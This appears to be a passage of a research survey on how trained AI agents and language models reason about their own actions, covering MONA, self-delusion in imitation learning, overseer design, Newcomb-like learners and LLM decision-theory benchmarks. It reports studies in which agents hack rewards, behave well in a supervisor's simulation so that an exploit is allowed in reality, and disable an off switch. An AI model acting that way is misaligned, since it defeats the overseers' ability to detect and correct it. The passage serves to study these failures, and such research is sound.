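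MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, such as hard-coding the expected answers to tests. The agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of an action. It may also take the first step of a longer trick by accident, because that step looks good in itself, and then exploit the result. The team considers this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such tricks, but admits that the possibility rules out a general guarantee. This is another case of the side-effect problem, in which the variable the agent disregards is its own future opportunities.

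MONA can make an agent less capable, because real overseers miss good ideas. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, MONA would find the best policy, and if they correctly valued how an expert would continue, it would do at least as well as that expert. The team's example of a missed idea is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so they would probably have trained a MONA agent not to play it. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could usually still detect and correct.

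A later test suggests that the overseer will be the hard part. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) rebuilt the box-pushing environment and, using data released with the original work, confirmed hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA with a perfect overseer. It then tried overseers that had to learn what to approve. In small pilot runs, the best of these also produced no hacking, but its agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. An agent that seldom gets a box into the hole has few chances to hack, so these runs are weak evidence that a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from hacking.

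## Whether trained systems treat their own outputs as evidence

Several of these designs succeed or fail depending on how the agent reasons about its own acts. The program on the hot computer chose the worse answer only if it conditioned on that answer. Two counterfactual oracles moved together from 20% to 92% only if each took its own report as evidence about the other's. A programmer can write a decision theory into an agent, but developers train most current AI systems, and training doesn't reveal which theory the trained system follows. Researchers have tried to find out by analysing common training methods and testing language models directly.

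### Learning from one's own actions

A sequence predictor, such as a language model, can be trained on recordings of an expert and then act by doing what it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't include this knowledge. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it calculates

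P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

It is now certain of a prize that it has only an even chance of getting. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on θ, and the model's choice does not. Intervening removes the factor P(a | θ) and gives the right answer:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

The sealed warnings have the same structure. Suppose a model learned to write such warnings without seeing any bank's books. After writing one itself, it would assign a 40% probability to a run, when the correct figure is 10%.

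Over a series of actions, the error can feed on itself. Ortega and colleagues use a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is an ordinary arm as if it is the best one, so the odds of "arm 3 is best" against "arm 1 is best" should fall to a third. But an expert would pull arm 3 six times as often if it were the best. A model that conditions on its own pull therefore multiplies the odds by

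6 × 1/3 = 2.

Losing has made the model more confident in arm 3. A win would multiply the odds by 18, so pulling an arm makes the model more confident in that arm whether it wins or loses.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls each for models that conditioned on their own actions and for models that treated their actions as interventions. Arm 1 was the best. One of the conditioning models pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times, another settled mostly on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three intervention models were mainly pulling arm 1 by the end. These results are consistent with the arithmetic, though six runs are weak evidence.

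Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem in language models with an imagined conversation. A fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it's tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. It has treated its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu. Something similar could happen on a larger scale if developers trained a model on web text it had written, because this would confirm its existing biases. Ortega and colleagues did not test a language model, and they expect the fault to be small wherever the model can observe what the expert knew. Such a model learns nothing more from its own act, like the smoker who has already noticed her craving.

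### Teaching a model to intervene

Their remedy changes how the model learns from the expert:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action.
2. It draws an action of its own from that prediction and performs it.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same position.
4. Training raises the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, whatever the model itself did.

Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because it grades the model on an action nobody took. The model learns to predict the world's responses from what actually happened. A stop-gradient keeps training from adjusting the model through the action it sampled. A fully trained model predicts the expert's next action given do(its own past actions) and everything it has observed.

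The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available to respond to whatever situations the model gets into. Recordings can't replace the expert, because no recording shows the expert finding a frog, and a model that finds one has nothing to imitate. Even if the recordings contain every possible sequence, one that begins with the model's action may come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open.

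In a conversation, any word may come from either the user or the model, so the system has to learn what each word implies in both cases. For a sequence of three symbols with two possible values each, it must distinguish 64 possible histories instead of 8, because each symbol also has two possible sources. Developers now usually train language models further on their own answers, which may teach the models some of this distinction, but the paper predates most of that work.

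### Asking for a high return

A related method labels each recorded episode with its return, or total reward. The user then asks the model to act as if the return had been high, and the model draws its action from P(a | return). Ortega and colleagues warn that this does not work in general. Two small examples show the two ways it can fail.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 5. Each appears in half of the recordings. If the user asks for a return of 10, Bayes' theorem gives

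P(gamble | return 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model always gambles and earns 1 on average instead of 5. This is the same mistake the factory agent makes with the lottery device, since conditioning on success attributes the luck that followed to the choice itself. Asking for a return of at least 5 lowers the chance of gambling to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, but the user has to know in advance which returns are reliably available.

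A more general correction is to relabel each episode with the average return of the action taken. Every gamble is then labeled 1 and every safe choice 5. The highest label the user can ask for is 5, and asking for it selects the safe option.

Relabelling doesn't help when the people in the recordings knew more than the model does, which is the case that concerns Ortega and colleagues. Imagine drivers who listen to the traffic report. On half of all days the motorway is clear, and they take it for a return of 10. On the other days they take the back road, which always returns 5. A jammed motorway would return −10, but none of them ever drives into the jam. The average return after choosing the motorway is therefore 10, and a model without the traffic report will choose it every day. Its real prospects are

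E(return | do(motorway)) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

A user who asks for 10 is in effect telling the model that the road is clear. The designers can correct this by giving the model the traffic report, or by letting it try the motorway and learn from the jams.

### How the evaluator computes the reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a score, so somebody has to decide how to calculate it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer. The overseer sees the action a and perhaps some facts o about the world, and pays the agent an estimate of the utility U that resulted. It can calculate this estimate as either

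r = E(U | a, o) or r = E(U | do(a), o).

The agent, in turn, can choose the action with the highest E(r | a) or the highest E(r | do(a)). The combined system therefore contains two decision theories, which may conflict. The table shows what happens in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

| Agent | Overseer | Choice if the overseer sees the money | Choice if the overseer sees only the action |
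|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

An overseer that sees the money doesn't also need to know the action, so it gives the same reward whether it uses EDT or CDT. The result then depends on how the agent reasons about what is in the box. In the last column, the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't observe. An overseer using EDT then rewards the agent as if one box had yielded $900,000 and two boxes $101,000. Even a causal agent takes one box, because its choice causes the higher reward. If the overseer uses CDT, taking two boxes always earns $1,000 more, so even an evidential agent takes both.

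A causal overseer agrees that an agent that took one box has probably just won a million dollars, but denies that this is a reason to take one box. Yet if it rewards the agent according to its best estimate of the winnings, it encourages one-boxing. To encourage two-boxing, which it considers rational, it has to base the reward on a figure it considers inaccurate.

Oesterheld concludes that an overseer who wants its own decision theory to prevail must give the score before it learns the outcome. This makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. The overseer's part of MONA works this way. By contrast, the counterfactual oracle's scorer waits for the true value of F, so the oracle's own theory prevails. This is why perfect scoring could not stop two evidential oracles from converging on 92%. When an overseer uses both the action and the results, Oesterheld advises designers to align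 the overseer's theory with the agent's. His proofs concern a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, so they don't establish which theory an agent will acquire as it learns.

### Learners in Newcomb-like problems

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try others. Their environments respond to the agent's whole policy as well as its actions. For example, if a make of self-driving car is known to be timid, other drivers will cut it off more often. Making the car drive boldly on randomly chosen days won't reveal this effect, because the other drivers don't know which days those are.

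Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not the individual choice. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the average rewards are

one box: 10x

two boxes: 10x + 5.

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every value of x. But the policy earns an average of x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always takes one box (x = 1). A learner that keeps trying both actions shifts towards two boxes because they earn 5 more, and ends up earning 5 when it could have earned 10.

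This is an instance of a general theorem. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects is still the best one given that the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate and it never stops exploring, then that policy is ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box because it never discovers what the second would add.

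These learners have no causal model and only average what came after each action, so their behavior doesn't show that they follow CDT. As Bell and colleagues point out, a problem where the predictor foresees each individual choice with fixed accuracy is an ordinary decision process. At 99% accuracy, taking one box would earn far more on average, so the same learner would do so. The result differs when the predictor knows only the policy, because it can't foresee random exploratory choices, and exploration therefore makes P(reward | a) equal to P(reward | do(a)).

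The same issue arises when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. When an agent plays a symmetric game against a player with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form an equilibrium when both players follow them. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, so a value-based learner can settle only on defecting.

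The same reasoning applies to the two forecasters at the bank. If both report 20% and explore independently, each finds that 92% scores worse, and both stay at 20%. But if their developers give both copies the same random numbers, they try 92% on the same mornings, score better on those mornings, and learn to publish the warning. So the choice of random numbers in training can determine whether the forecasters behave like causal or evidential reasoners.

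Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and nothing otherwise, and Death knows the traveller's policy. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always takes the currently favoured action, apart from occasional exploration, can't do this, so it keeps switching between cities. A learner whose choice probabilities change smoothly with its estimates of each action's value can. In simulations of a variant where the right policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, this second type reliably learned that policy as long as its randomness decreased slowly. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win earns 1, both types seemed to cycle forever, although Bell and colleagues could not prove this.

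Bell and colleagues leave other learning methods to future work, including policy gradients, which developers often use for language models. The basic policy gradient method makes an action more likely if it scored better than average, and treats the scores as fixed. A short calculation suggests that in the problem above, where two-boxing scores 5 more than one-boxing, this method would lower x, even though the policy's total reward, 5 + 5x, rises with x. It ignores the predictor's response to the policy, just as training with a stop-gradient ignores the readers' response to a forecast. Methods that compare whole policies by their total reward do count the predictor's response, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to maximise evidential expected utility.

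### When someone overrides the agent

The choice between scoring actions and scoring policies also affects how an agent responds to supervision. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examine cases where the action carried out differs from the one that the agent's policy chose. A supervisor may have blocked it, for instance, or the agent's motors may be damaged. They compare four algorithms:

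- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, as if nobody could override that next action.
- Virtual Sarsa does the same with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was really carried out, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

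Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two ignore overrides. If they try every action in every situation often enough, they learn the policy that would be best without overrides. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores any override of its current action. Evolution strategies seek the policy that earns the most with the overrides in place.

In one test environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

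| Algorithm | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages are calculated from the rules of the environment, with no discount on later rewards. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest average reward, which is to behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor allows the exploit in reality. The two algorithms that ignore the supervisor get caught every time they enter reality. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably preferable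 because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Two further environments, adapted from earlier work, show a drawback of ignoring changes to the agent's actions. In one, the agent can disable a switch that lets a supervisor stop it. In the other, it can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore such changes whether they come from the supervisor or the whisky, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

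Designers can sometimes get both right by choosing what to record. If the whisky environment recorded the move the agent intended instead of the one it made, drunkenness would count as a fact about the world, and a Q-learning agent would learn to stay sober. This works only for changes that depend on what the policy does in the current situation, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who runs the policy in a simulation first.

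These agents resemble the ignorant forecaster more than the indifferent one. Their learning rule leaves out the effect of an override instead of cancelling it through the reward, and their table of values doesn't record that someone stopped them. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every action in every situation, so it isn't clear how far the results extend to a large network that can form its own model of its supervisor.

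### What language models say about decision theory

Language models are trained with a mixture of methods, so it's hard to predict from theory alone how they will reason, but researchers can at least ask them. DTBench does this with 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in some situation. The other 130 ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take one box, and don't affect the score. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

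In the December 2024 paper that introduced the questions, models that did better on the skill questions or on general tests of ability were more likely to favour one-boxing, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026). Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This may be because more capable models find the evidential argument more convincing, or because they have absorbed more of the online writing that defends one-boxing.

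*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that models current in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion case. This pair of answers matches neither simple EDT nor CDT. It fits functional decision theory, because the lesion, unlike the predictor's guess, does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. However, a model that had learned the popular answer to each puzzle separately would give the same pair.

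Comparing models' choices in problems with the same structure can help distinguish these explanations. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, mentions pilot results in which models were less inclined to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma than to take one box. An agent that consistently treated its choice as evidence would do both. The post also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

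How cautiously a model draws causal conclusions can also depend on what it is asked for. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an experiment with four models and 480 trials, which presented the same statistical relationship either for academic scrutiny or with a request for practical recommendations. All four models were much less cautious when asked for recommendations. A model that can explain the difference between P(x | a) and P(x | do(a)) in a test may therefore still confuse the two when asked for advice.

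### How language models choose

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity, but its rate then fell back to zero. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

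The models' written reasoning suggests what causes the change. Some models treat the similarity score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that it otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few models assume that a player who doesn't match them does the opposite. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, and the threshold rises to 75%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to describe the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, which is the causal argument for defecting.

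Kundu and colleagues used another model to search the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Appeals to the player's own payoff were common throughout, while appeals to the welfare of both players were rare. As similarity rose, the argument that similar reasoners will reach the same choice appeared more often. This suggests that the models cooperate to increase their own payoff rather than out of concern for the other player. But the reasoning is itself model output, so it can't fully establish why a model chose as it did.

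Other results make it harder to call these models careful evidential reasoners. Three of them cooperated somewhat when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the researchers described the same comparison in terms of differences. The benchmark used to calculate the score hardly mattered, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated it as high and cooperated more reliably. An agent that treated its choice as evidence should respond to the quality of that evidence, but these models seem to respond largely to the suggestion that they are alike.

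This result is worrying for the employer with two forecasters. If the forecasters were language models like the six that responded to similarity, a remark in their instructions that they were running on the same system might be enough to make both publish 92%.
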